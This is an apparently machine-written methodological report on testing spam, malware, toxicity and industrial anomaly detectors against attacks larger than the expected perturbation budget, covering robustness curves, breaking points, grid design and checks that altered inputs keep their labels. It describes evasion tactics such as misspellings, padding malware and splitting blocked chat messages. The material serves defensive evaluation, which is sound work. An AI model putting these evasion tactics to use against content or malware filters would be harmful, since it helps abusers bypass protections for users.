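# Stress-testing detection models beyond the attacker's expected perturbation budget

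## What the test measures and why it goes past the expected attack

A detection model, or detector, is a classifier that flags a particular kind of input, usually an unwanted one, such as spam, malware, network intrusions or machine-written text. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score is above a fixed threshold.

A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate email. Each legitimate email flagged is a false positive. Losing a real email is usually worse than reading an unwanted one, so operators tend to choose a false-positive rate they can tolerate, such as 1%, and use the threshold that produces it. That threshold is the detector's operating point. The detector's nominal detection is the share of unwanted inputs it catches at that point when nobody has tampered with the inputs.

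Evasion means changing an input so that its score drops below the detection threshold while the input still does its job, as when altered spam still advertises or altered malware still runs. The perturbation rate is the share of the input's characters, words or features that the attacker changes. A 10% word rate on a 200-word message changes 20 words. Sometimes a count or a distance is a more natural measure, so this report uses "perturbation level" to cover all three. The rate for a given count depends on the input's length, since 20 changed words are 10% of that message but only 2% of a 1,000-word one.

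Attackers have reason to limit their changes because large ones can make an attack less effective, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. Heavily altered spam conveys its message less well, and a malicious PDF file that grows too large infects fewer machines because it takes longer to send. Evaluators use such limits to set the expected budget, which is the largest perturbation they assume a realistic attacker will use. The simulated attacker starts from an input x and looks for the altered version x′ with the lowest score g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the level under test. An ordinary robustness test sets d_max at or below the expected budget, while an above-budget test continues to larger values.

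Such a test yields several numbers that are easy to confuse because they are often all percentages. Suppose a spam filter has a nominal detection of 98%. The evaluator expects attackers to change at most 10% of the words, tries several attacks at that level, and finds that the most damaging one lowers detection to 85%, which is the worst-case detection at the expected budget. The evaluator has also decided in advance that a filter catching less than half of the spam is useless, and finds that detection drops below this floor once attackers may change 12% of the words. The breaking point is therefore 12%, which is an amount of change, not a detection rate. Dividing it by the expected budget gives a budget margin of 1.2. The filter fails just two percentage points past the assumed limit, which the evaluator could not have learned from the 98% or the 85%.

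The "worst-case" figure is the lowest detection rate the evaluator found. A better attack might lower it further, so the figure is an upper bound on detection in the true worst case. Evaluators often give the simulated attacker complete knowledge of the detector to get closer to it. In their chapter on support vector machines (a standard family of classifiers), Biggio and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on performance under attack. This is right as long as the search finds the attacker's best available change, but if the search gets stuck, the detector looks better than it is.

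### Where the practice comes from

Designers usually test a classifier on held-out data, on the assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, pointed out that an attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. Researchers had simulated attacks before, but mostly with procedures designed for a single application. The paper proposed a general what-if analysis to run before deployment. The designer specifies what the attacker wants, knows about the classifier and can change, then works out the attacker's best attack and measures the damage.

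Their spam experiment shows why the amount of change became the horizontal axis. They trained eight filters, one for each combination of two learning methods (a linear support vector machine and logistic regression) and four vocabulary sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The training set was 10,000 emails from a public collection, and the test set was the next 10,000 by date. The simulated attacker knew each filter completely and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in every spam email. The researchers raised that limit step by step. Both kinds of filter add up word weights, so the best attack at each limit can be computed exactly.

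With no words changed, the eight filters performed almost alike, and on the ordinary test a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack they declined at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed ahead of the others at every level. All eight eventually failed completely, somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, by which point every spam email in the test got through. (The simulation needs to alter only the filter's record of which words an email contains, not the email itself, so whether a spam with 40 altered words would still sell anything is a separate matter.)

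In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues made it an explicit step to repeat the evaluation with other levels of attacker knowledge or capability, or with a different attack scenario. They tested a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords, the labels marking what kinds of object a file contains. They let the attacker add up to 50 keywords per file and recorded how many malicious files went undetected at a 0.5% false-positive rate. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear version. A test that stopped at two or three would have missed most of the decline in detection.

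By 2017 the resulting plot was known as the security evaluation curve, the name Biggio and Roli (2017) use in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade. It plots worst-case detection or accuracy against perturbation level, and "robustness curve" means the same thing here. Biggio and Roli wanted the curve to make comparisons fairer, because the more accurate of two classifiers on clean data may be the more fragile one under attack. They also wanted it to support statements of the form "if the change is no larger than ε, performance drops by no more than δ".

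That second aim put them at odds with much of the work on image recognition, where researchers had been looking for the smallest change that fools a model. Biggio and Roli accept that smallest changes are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but object that an attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop there and will push the input as deep into the wrong class as the limit allows. They also argue that averaging the smallest successful changes supports a claim about an average level of perturbation, not about the worst case. The argument seems sound, though they go a little far in writing that the curve "ensures" the ε–δ statement. A measured curve supports that statement only to the extent that the attack used to produce it was close to the best possible.

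The curve was also used to test detectors against attackers their designers had not planned for. Some designers harden a classifier by treating learning as a game against an attacker with an assumed objective. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) asked what happens if real attackers do not share that objective. They compared an ordinary support vector machine with three hardened ones, including their own, under an attacker who lowers the score as far as the perturbation limit allows. They measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate as they raised the limit.

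On spam, all four classifiers initially performed well and about equally. As the attack grew, two of the three hardened classifiers did better than the ordinary one, but the third, NashSVM, showed no improvement even though its training had included a simulated attacker. The same two also did better under attack on malicious PDF files, though their detection without an attack was slightly lower. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to how evenly a classifier spreads its weight across words, because an attacker must change more words when the weights are even. Hardening a classifier against one assumed attacker can therefore help against another, but the NashSVM result shows that it does not always do so.

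### Why the test continues past the expected budget

An obvious objection to testing past the expected attack is that it wastes effort if the evaluator has thought carefully about which attacks are practical. Every text filter fails if the attacker may rewrite the whole message, and it would be silly to mark a filter down for that.

The simplest reason to test beyond the expected attack is that the budget is an estimate and may be wrong. In Biggio and colleagues' experiment on network intrusion detection, the choice of detector depends on that estimate. They studied a different type of attack, poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad examples to the detector's training data, so they measured attack strength as the share of that data that was contaminated. They compared two settings of the same detector. The first was slightly better on clean data but worse at about 1% contamination, while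 the second's performance barely changed until contamination passed 30%. They recommended the second setting unless the designer thinks it unrealistic that an attacker could contaminate more than 1% of the data. A designer who assumed a limit of half a percent, and tested no further, could easily have chosen the first. If that estimate had been too low by a percentage point or two, detection would have been much worse, and the designer's own tests would have given no warning.

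Even when the budget is correct, a test that ends there can miss differences between detectors, because two that perform equally at the budget can decline at different speeds beyond it. The filter described earlier has 85% worst-case detection at a 10% word rate and a breaking point of 12%. A rival filter might also reach 85% at 10% but not break until 25%, which gives it a budget margin of 2.5. A test that ends at the budget would rank the two as tied. The eight spam filters above performed similarly at level zero and then diverged, and the same could happen from some other level.

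Defences can also stop working abruptly as perturbations grow. Biggio and Roli report an experiment on a humanoid robot's vision system, which sorts images into 28 kinds of object. The researchers added a step that rejects any image too unlike the training examples. The step helped against small perturbations but stopped helping against larger ones, even though the altered pictures still looked nothing like the objects the system mistook them for. This answers part of the objection, because the system failed well before the input had really turned into something else. The failure was therefore a real weakness, not an artefact of a test that allowed absurdly large changes.

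Testing with very large perturbations also checks whether the attack itself works. A detector can look robust only because the attack was weak, and Biggio and Roli describe a case of this. In 2013, the security researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested. They suspected that the detector's complex nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. But attacks designed for nonlinear classifiers did succeed against detectors of this type, as Šrndić and Laskov showed in a later paper. Biggio and Roli think the original attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

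Testing a wide range of levels gives some protection against this mistake. An attacker with almost unlimited freedom could make the input nearly identical to a harmless one, so detection should collapse at the highest levels, as it did for all eight spam filters by 50 words. If detection stays high there, the attack is probably broken, so evaluators check that an effectively unbounded attack succeeds before they trust the results at smaller levels. But a restriction on the kind of change allowed could also, in principle, keep some inputs detectable no matter how much the attacker adds. In the PDF experiments, for example, the attacker could add objects but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file.

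Detection at five times the expected budget need not count as much as detection at the budget itself. The less certain the estimate of the budget, the more the above-budget results should influence a decision, and the estimate may be very uncertain for a new detector facing attackers nobody has yet observed.

### Other budgets and other attacks

In this literature, "budget" can mean a limit on how much an attacker may change, or a separate limit on how many queries she may send to the detector or how much computing time she may spend looking for a good change. In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, the perturbation limit ran up to 50 added keywords per file. Separately, a less informed attacker received 100 sample files, labelled by the target detector, which she used to train a stand-in copy and plan her attack. She did only slightly worse than an attacker with full knowledge.

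The number of queries an attacker can make is separate from how much of the message they can change. An attacker with a million queries may still be able to change only ten words. An above-budget test raises the perturbation limit. Extra queries or computing time help the attacker find a more damaging change within the same limit, which can lower the detector's performance at every perturbation size. A claim that a detector withstood "stronger attacks" could refer to either kind of increase, so it is worth checking which one the evaluators tested.

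Testing stronger versions of one attack also doesn't replace testing a different kind of attack. Biggio and colleagues also tested an identity check that combines a face match with a fingerprint match, set to wrongly accept one impostor in a thousand. They simulated a perfect copy of one trait at a time. The system accepted about 10% of impostors with a copied face and about 70% with a copied fingerprint. The difference came entirely from which trait the impostor copied, since the attack had no adjustable strength.

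Around 2005, spammers began putting their messages inside attached images, which left text filters with little or nothing to score. A filter that still worked when attackers changed 40% of the words would have done no better against these emails than one that failed at 5%. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that simulated attacks cover only the threats somebody has already thought of, and that unpredictable ones remain an open problem.

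## Setting the expected budget and the levels above it

To set an expected budget, an evaluator has to work out what attackers can change, pick a unit for measuring the change, and look at how much real attackers change. How far above the budget the test should go depends on how wrong the budget estimate could be.

### What the attacker can change

Every robustness test has to limit the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker with no limits could defeat any detector by flipping bits in the model's stored weights or breaking the software that feeds it data. A sensible limit is usually based on what the attacker has to preserve.

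*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker is given an input she did not choose and must alter it imperceptibly. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has more freedom and can visibly change the picture, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. Spammers and malware writers can create an input from scratch, provided it delivers the advertisement or the malicious code. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera in view of guards only has to look like a real person with an uncovered face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

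Some changes that are possible on a computer might not survive delivery. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested spam detectors against changes that a reader cannot see, such as invisible characters and look-alike letters. A phone network could in principle have removed these, so the researchers sent ten messages of each kind from one Android phone to another and to an iPhone, using both ordinary SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The changes arrived intact every time. The check covered only three handsets, but it took little effort, and a failure would have meant taking that kind of change out of the budget.

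### Choosing a unit

The unit of a perturbation budget can matter more than the number. In a sentence of 12 words and about 60 letters, changing one letter alters 8% of the words but less than 2% of the letters. A 10% budget measured in words lets the attacker alter one word. Measured in letters, it allows six changes, which she could spread over six words, half the sentence. The letter budget therefore makes her far more dangerous to a filter that looks up whole words.

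*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) also counts the attacker's computing time, combining it with the size of the change in a single budget and weighting it by how much time matters. This makes sense for attacks that must happen in real time, and some attacks that make only small changes score very high on this measure. A combined budget is awkward for an above-budget test, though, because it mixes the size of the change with the length of the search.

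After choosing the unit, the evaluator should convert the budget into something a person can inspect. This is easy with a word budget, since someone can change that many words of a spam email and see whether it still works as an advertisement. It is harder when a detector scores computed features, such as the average packet size of a network connection. The network case later in the report includes a worked example.

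### Checking the budget against real users

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built a test set for toxic-comment detectors from misspellings that people had written online. They took about 132,000 comments from a public collection and used a language model trained to detect toxicity to find the word in each that most affected the comment's toxicity score. They then replaced that word with a variant from social media, such as one with repeated letters, missing letters or symbols in place of letters. Paid reviewers judged whether each variant was a plausible substitute, and 1,339 of the 2,120 altered sentences passed.

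Every comment in the set is toxic, so a detector's accuracy on it is its detection rate. At a score threshold of 0.5, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, caught 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the altered ones. One misspelled word per sentence therefore lowered Perspective's detection rate by 14 percentage points. The next best model on the altered sentences caught 55.7%.

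NoisyHate is good evidence about the kinds of change people make, but it can't be used to set a budget. Ye and colleagues altered exactly one word per sentence because reviewers would have rejected a whole sentence over one poor substitution. They also sampled rare kinds of misspelling more often than they occur online. And people misspell words for reasons other than getting past filters; the instructions to reviewers mention attracting attention and making jokes.

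More recent field data suggest that misspelling may be a fairly small part of the problem. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied toxic posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform, and Reddit about otome games, a genre of romance games played mostly by women. Of the distinct toxic expressions they found, 39.89% on Weibo and 22.77% on Reddit used variation, mostly slang and memes. Swapping characters for similar-looking or similar-sounding ones, which many robustness tests simulate, made up only 5.03% on Weibo and 0.33% on Reddit. Even a carefully set budget for character swaps would have covered very little of the variation in these posts.

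These percentages count distinct expressions, so they aren't perturbation rates, which measure how much of a post its writer changed. In a pilot study in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), annotators marked 121 of 1,476 toxic sentences, about 8%, as deliberately altered to get past moderation. That figure measures how common evasion was in the sample, but not how much of each sentence was changed.

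Field data also tend to miss successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because they started from posts that a detector had flagged, which excluded those that evaded it. Measuring perturbation rates in a company's blocked messages has the same problem, and the missing messages may well be the most heavily altered.

A perturbation rate measured per message can miss evasion entirely. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined 12,612 messages from 94 users of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. It selected users whose messages the filter had masked at least seven times, so the sample reflects persistent users rather than typical ones. Users reworded messages, respelled words, used code words, and tried variants until one got through, but most often they split a blocked message over several consecutive lines. Each line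 can then have a perturbation rate of zero, because no word in it needs to be altered. A budget for a chat filter would have to cover whole conversations, perhaps by limiting how many lines the attacker may use.

A practical way to set the expected budget is to collect evasive messages from the detector's own traffic, including ones that users reported or staff found by hand, and measure how much of each message the sender changed. If senders changed no more than 8% of the words in 95 out of 100 messages, a budget of 10% would cover nearly all of them.

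Even a good sample can date quickly because it reflects the filter running at the time, and attackers have little reason to change more than they need to. In research from 2017, one misspelling lowered Perspective's toxicity score for a sentence from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tried the same misspelled sentence in 2022, it scored 0.88. People who relied on that trick would by then have needed a different one or a larger change.

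### Attackers who can make large changes

Research on image classifiers has often used very small budgets, on the assumption that nobody should notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may go undiscovered for longer, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can still try an obvious one.

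Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was then the best defence of its kind. Its designers had built it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits unchanged and altered the background without limit. The defence failed on every image, although the digits were still readable. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts to produce an error.

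Testing at higher levels, such as 0.6 or 0.9, would not have isolated this weakness, because the altered images were so far from the originals that a limit loose enough to allow them would also have allowed images of other digits. Past some level, the test would have counted images that really did show something else as the classifier's mistakes. The scale also fits human perception badly. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it counts as a large change.

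A fixed budget can be wrong because the number is too small or because the scale doesn't measure what limits the attacker. Testing above the budget helps only with the first problem. For the second, the evaluator needs a separate robustness curve for each kind of change attackers might make, such as misspelling words or adding text.

An attacker who can choose her starting point may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. A filter with a nominal detection rate of 98% misses two spam emails in every hundred, so a spammer who writes 50 quite different versions of an advertisement can expect about one to get through unaltered. They add that many defences against small perturbations make more errors on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. A robustness curve should therefore always include zero perturbation.

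Perturbation budgets can still be useful for detectors. Gilmer and colleagues exclude some earlier work on spam from their criticism because it limited the number of changes for a realistic reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but that a classifier that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The second claim seems right for images, where an attacker can set any pixel to any value. It is less certain for malware or network traffic, where a small change to a detector's features may not correspond to any program that runs or any connection that works.

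### Severity tiers for industrial detectors

In some systems no single number can serve as a budget. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors that look for abnormal readings in industrial plants. He used data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and from the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant. The real plant had 143 channels and the simulator had 53, each carrying one sensor reading or control signal. To recordings of normal operation, he added nine kinds of disturbance on the real plant and seven on the simulator, all of which an attacker might cause, such as a drifting sensor or a replay of old readings.

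In Blakely's experiment the disturbance is the attack, so larger disturbances are usually easier to detect, unlike in the spam examples, where the spammer's changes hide the attack and larger changes make it harder to detect. Small disturbances are therefore the difficult cases, and testing above the budget mainly checks that the detectors work.

The channels also measure different quantities in different units. On the simulator, Blakely treated rates of change up to 0.053 units per second as admissible on one channel and up to 275.67 on another. A single limit would have been meaningless, so he gave each channel its own admissible range, based on declared engineering limits where they existed and on the channel's recorded behaviour where they did not. He then defined four tiers of severity relative to that range.

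Within a tier, Blakely drew the size of each disturbance at random from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, control where the numbers cluster. The numbers form a narrow hump if both parameters are large and pile up at the two ends if both are below 1. He converted each number b into a reading with the formula x = ℓ + S·b, where ℓ is the bottom of the channel's range and S is the width of that range. The parameters below are for one simulator channel whose reading is normally slightly above the middle of its range.

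| Tier | Where the draws fall | α | β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to the channel's normal level, with its normal variability | 53.63 | 43.73 | Admissible |
| 2 | Spread widely around the normal level | 4.36 | 3.55 | Admissible |
| 3 | Mostly near the two ends of the range | 0.44 | 0.36 | Admissible |
| 4 | Mostly near the two ends of a wider range | 0.42 | 0.38 | Widened past both bounds |

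Only tier 4 goes past the admissible bounds, extending the range at each end by ten times the channel's normal standard deviation. For the channel in the table, that standard deviation is about 5% of the range, so tier 4 roughly doubles the width. In the April 2026 slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely called this tier a positive control, meaning a case that a working detector must catch. He also wrote that a detector that catches only this tier has no operational value.

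Tiers differ from perturbation limits because the first three draw from the same range with different probabilities, so a single tier 1 disturbance can be larger than a single tier 3 one. Disturbances also last longer in higher tiers. If detection rises from one tier to the next, the design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of duration.

Blakely reported his main results at tier 2 because tier 1 is designed to be hard to tell from normal operation, and at tiers 3 and 4 a simple alarm on out-of-range readings should catch some disturbances anyway. He used a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds. The best of the four classical statistical detectors reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and seven of nine on the real plant. The better of the two neural-network detectors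 reached 0.89 or more on two disturbances on the simulator, but never more than 0.12 on the real plant.

To compare tiers, Blakely used the AUC, which is the probability that a disturbed reading gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the real plant, the average AUC rose from tier 1 to tier 4 for nine of the 11 detectors and stayed flat for the other two. The pattern was less consistent at fixed false-positive rates. Of the 55 combinations of detector and false-positive rate, six showed at least one drop between tiers on the real plant, and five did on the simulator.

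The simple out-of-range alarm detected less than the tier names suggest. On a disturbance that deliberately drives readings out of range, it flagged none of the disturbed readings at tiers 1 and 2, 66.7% at tier 3 and 83.3% at tier 4. Across the eight disturbances it could check, its median detection rate was zero at tier 3 and 10.9% at tier 4. Many disturbances in the "severe" tiers evidently kept readings out of range for little of the time.

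The change-point detector, which looks for rapid changes, did slightly worse than chance on the same disturbance, with an AUC of about 0.44 at all four severity tiers. This disturbance holds a sensor at a fixed value, so its readings change less than a healthy sensor's. Without the control condition, an evaluator could easily have blamed the poor results at the lower tiers on the disturbances being small.

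For his main results, Blakely's software clamped the disturbed readings, moving any that had gone outside the admissible range back inside it. On the real plant this altered 16.1% of the disturbed rows of data at tier 4, 4.9% at tier 3 and none at the lower tiers, so tier 4 was a weaker control than its definition implies. When he also ran the plant data without clamping, no detector's average AUC differed by more than 0.010. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only five runs per detector his significance test could not have reached the usual 5% level whatever the data.

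Blakely did not design any disturbance to evade a particular detector, so the detection rates don't describe an attacker who adapts. The admissible ranges are mostly estimates. Only two of the simulator's 53 channels have limits from the process description, and none are declared for the real plant, so a reading outside its range may still be physically possible. The plant's record contains no startups or shutdowns. Readings probably vary more at those times, so a budget based on this record could be too small for a plant that is starting up.

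### Choosing the levels above the budget

Blakely's April slides describe a planned later step that would measure detection continuously as the disturbance grows, but the October results use the four tiers. Four broad levels can show a trend but can't locate a breaking point precisely.

Setting the test levels as multiples of the expected budget is convenient because the budget margin is also a multiple. If the expected budget is 10% of words, levels of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the budget are 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50% of words. Multiples also let us plot a spam filter and a malware detector on the same axis, although doubling the budget may be much harder for one attacker than for the other.

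The levels should be closest together just above the expected budget, because small errors in estimating it are likely and a sudden drop there matters most. An example with invented figures compares the spam filter from the previous section, which breaks at 12%, with a new filter.

| Words the attacker may change | Worst-case detection, first filter | Worst-case detection, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
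| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 12% | 48% | 78% |
| 14% | 31% | 69% |
| 16% | 25% | 57% |
| 18% | 22% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

An evaluator who tested only at 0%, 10% and 20% would get identical results for the two filters. With a floor of 50%, both would first fail at 20%, giving each a budget margin of 2. Drawing a straight line between the points at 10% and 20% would put both breaking points at about 15.4%, which is also wrong. Testing every two percentage points shows that the first filter fails at 12% and the rival at 18%, so their margins are 1.2 and 1.8. If attackers change 13% of the words, the first filter is below the floor while the rival still catches most of the spam.

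The evaluator has to run every attack at each level, so testing many levels takes a lot of work. Starting with a coarse grid and adding levels wherever detection drops sharply takes less. The evaluator might test the midpoint whenever detection falls by more than 15 percentage points between neighbouring levels, and stop once those levels are one percentage point of words apart. In the example, the first extra test would be at 15%, where the two filters already differ clearly.

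Short inputs limit how closely the budget levels can be spaced. In a 12-word message, limits of 10% and 12% both allow one changed word, and the attacker can change a second only at about 17%. If most messages are that short, it is better to set the levels as numbers of words, or to measure changes in characters.

The top level should be at least the highest budget anyone involved considers plausible. If estimates run from 5% to 20% of words and the evaluator settles on 10%, the grid has to reach 20%, twice the expected budget. One much higher level also helps check that the attack works at all, but very large changes can remove whatever made the input harmful. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* describes this problem in industrial systems, where too large a change can turn an attack into a genuinely normal reading. The next section covers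 how to check for this.

The evaluator should set the budget, the unit, the levels, the detection floor and any rule for adding levels before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the test to suit the detector. Someone who sees the first filter fail at 12% could stop the published curve at 11%. They could also decide that 8% was a more realistic budget, which would raise the margin from 1.2 to 1.5 without any change to the filter.

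Blakely fixed his false-positive rate before he saw any results. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) went further and fixed the order of the whole evaluation. The study kept the total size of the change constant and varied how concentrated it could be. It ran the unrestricted attack first, then a predefined series of tighter restrictions, and chose one restriction by a rule based on how much of the attack's success each one preserved. It ran its other checks only after that, so their results could not affect the choice.

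## Checking that heavily perturbed inputs keep their label

A spammer who replaces half the words in an email may end up with a message that no longer advertises anything. A filter that lets this message through is correct, but a robustness test that still labels the message as spam records a miss. The main objection to above-budget tests is that the more the attacker changes, the more of the recorded misses may be correct answers.

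The objection fits how researchers define an attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires a change δ to an input x to preserve its true label h\*(x), so that h\*(x + δ) = h\*(x). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also include a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could sensibly label. Heavily altered spam can therefore remain spam, turn into a harmless message or become gibberish, and it is a valid test input only if it remains spam.

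The kind of input determines what the attacker has to preserve. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent email with a bank's logo, which has to look genuine to the recipient. The limit on changes to the logo is perceptual. For a toxic comment the limit is semantic, because the comment can look odd as long as readers still understand the insult. For malware the limit is functional, because the program has to run and do its damage, whatever its code looks like.

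### Images

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, attacked image classifiers with very large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they allowed a distance of 4.7 between the original and altered pixel values, about 15 times the 0.314 they used in training. Attacks on ordinary models produced images that looked like noisy versions of the originals, while attacks on models trained to resist perturbations often produced images that looked like real examples of another class. Tsipras and colleagues note that changes this large can change what an image actually shows.

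The same perturbation level can be valid for one detector and invalid for another, because an attack can fool a fragile model with meaningless noise but may have to change the image's content to fool a robust one. An evaluator who checks the altered images for one detector therefore can't assume that the result holds for another.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often altering an image changes the label people give it. They altered images of handwritten digits to look like other digits, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. An automated method succeeded on 21% of images with the 0.3 limit and 37% with the 0.4 limit. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand, the success rate with the 0.4 limit was 88%. A limit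 that looks fairly safe when tested with an automated method may therefore be far too loose when a person sets out to change the label.

They also tested a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on the standard test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched 96% of the original labels but only 63% of the new labels people gave. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, so the classifier's answers counted as right even when it ignored changes that had turned one digit into another.

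Invalid images also occur at ordinary budgets. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), successful attacks within this limit "not infrequently" also changed what people saw in the image, although this was an informal observation rather than a count.

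A person can notice that a photograph of a horse is speckled and still see a horse, so an evaluator shouldn't discard an input just because it looks altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people easily spotted perturbations at the same limit, and suggested that such images are too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. That standard makes sense if a person is watching for tampering, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of a real attacker who needed changes to go unnoticed.

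### Text

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short film and service reviews, some altered using nine word-replacement attacks. The attacks had changed up to 40% of the words, and all the altered reviews had fooled a model. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.78% of the originals.

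Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed people's interpretation of about 28% of the altered texts. This seems too high, because participants also gave the wrong label to about 11% of the originals. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the attacks' effect.

The choice of attack mattered a lot. For two of the nine attacks, participants were right only 55.4% of the time, little better than tossing a coin, while for four others they were right more than 84% of the time. But the share of words changed had no detectable correlation with whether people chose the right label. Larger changes made the reviews less clear and more suspicious without making the labels measurably less valid. Evaluators therefore can't throw out a text level just because it is high. (The reviews had at most 50 words, and the result may not carry over to longer texts or other labels.)

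Changes to letters tend to be less likely to alter a text's label than changes to words. *HotFlip* (2017) found that its character changes rarely altered the meaning of a sentence, and warned that word changes were much more likely to. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) asked paid workers whether the word swaps used by several attacks preserved meaning, and they tended to disagree. Labels are probably harder to preserve in film reviews than in spam, because changing one adjective can reverse a review, while an advertisement with a few odd words is usually still an advertisement.

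The label on machine-written text is hard to check because it describes where the text came from, which nobody can confirm by reading it. If software makes all the changes, the text is still machine-written however many words differ, but its quality falls, as researchers have measured for attacks on AI-text detectors. If a person rewrites most of the text by hand, the evaluator needs to have set a rule in advance for when it stops counting as machine-written.

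### Malware

Nobody reads a malicious program's code before falling victim to it, so a heavily altered version can be as useful to the attacker as the original. Gimenez and colleagues argue that the size of the change is therefore no limit at all, as long as the program keeps working. Attackers can automatically add useless sections to a program, whereas removing some of its existing features may require the source code. (Some detectors exploit this difference by making sure that added content never lowers the score.)

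A program that is mostly padding can still steal passwords, so the evaluator has no reason to exclude it based on its appearance, although there are practical limits on file size.

Many tests change the detector's numerical features without building an altered program. Gimenez and colleagues point out that it is hard to construct a program that matches a given set of features. Even a tiny change can make the input invalid, because the altered numbers may describe a program that can't exist, just as a network record can list an average packet size larger than its largest packet.

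### Checking the altered inputs

Automatic constraints come first because they are fast enough to apply to every input during the attack. They can forbid impossible combinations of features, keep the link in a spam email unchanged or allow only synonyms as replacement words. But they can't establish whether an input has kept its label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always ranks inputs with the same label as closer than inputs with a different one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, which would make the detector unnecessary.

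The results of simple automatic checks can also differ from people's judgments. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%. As the changes grew, the checker found more errors and people reported fewer.

The size of the change and the model's confidence are also poor guides to whether an input keeps its label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while keeping the attacked model's answers unchanged. That model stayed 100% accurate, with almost total confidence. A separately trained model, which Borji used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the images at a large perturbation. Random noise of the same size reduced the second model's accuracy much further, to about 15%.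 A trial with five people also found a gap between the attacked model and human viewers, but the trial was too small to show much about the gap's size.

The evaluator next runs functional tests on inputs that have to do something, such as programs. The original and altered programs run in the same isolated environment, and the evaluator compares their harmful behaviour, since a program that starts without an error may no longer steal or encrypt anything. Some malware hides its behaviour when it detects a virtual machine, so without running the original, the evaluator might wrongly blame the perturbation for the inactivity.

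For images and text, people then relabel a sample from every perturbation level and every attack, because attacks can differ widely in how well they preserve the label. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) manually checked altered programming tasks and found that one set of perturbations generally preserved the meaning, while the more aggressive attacks in another set risked changing it.

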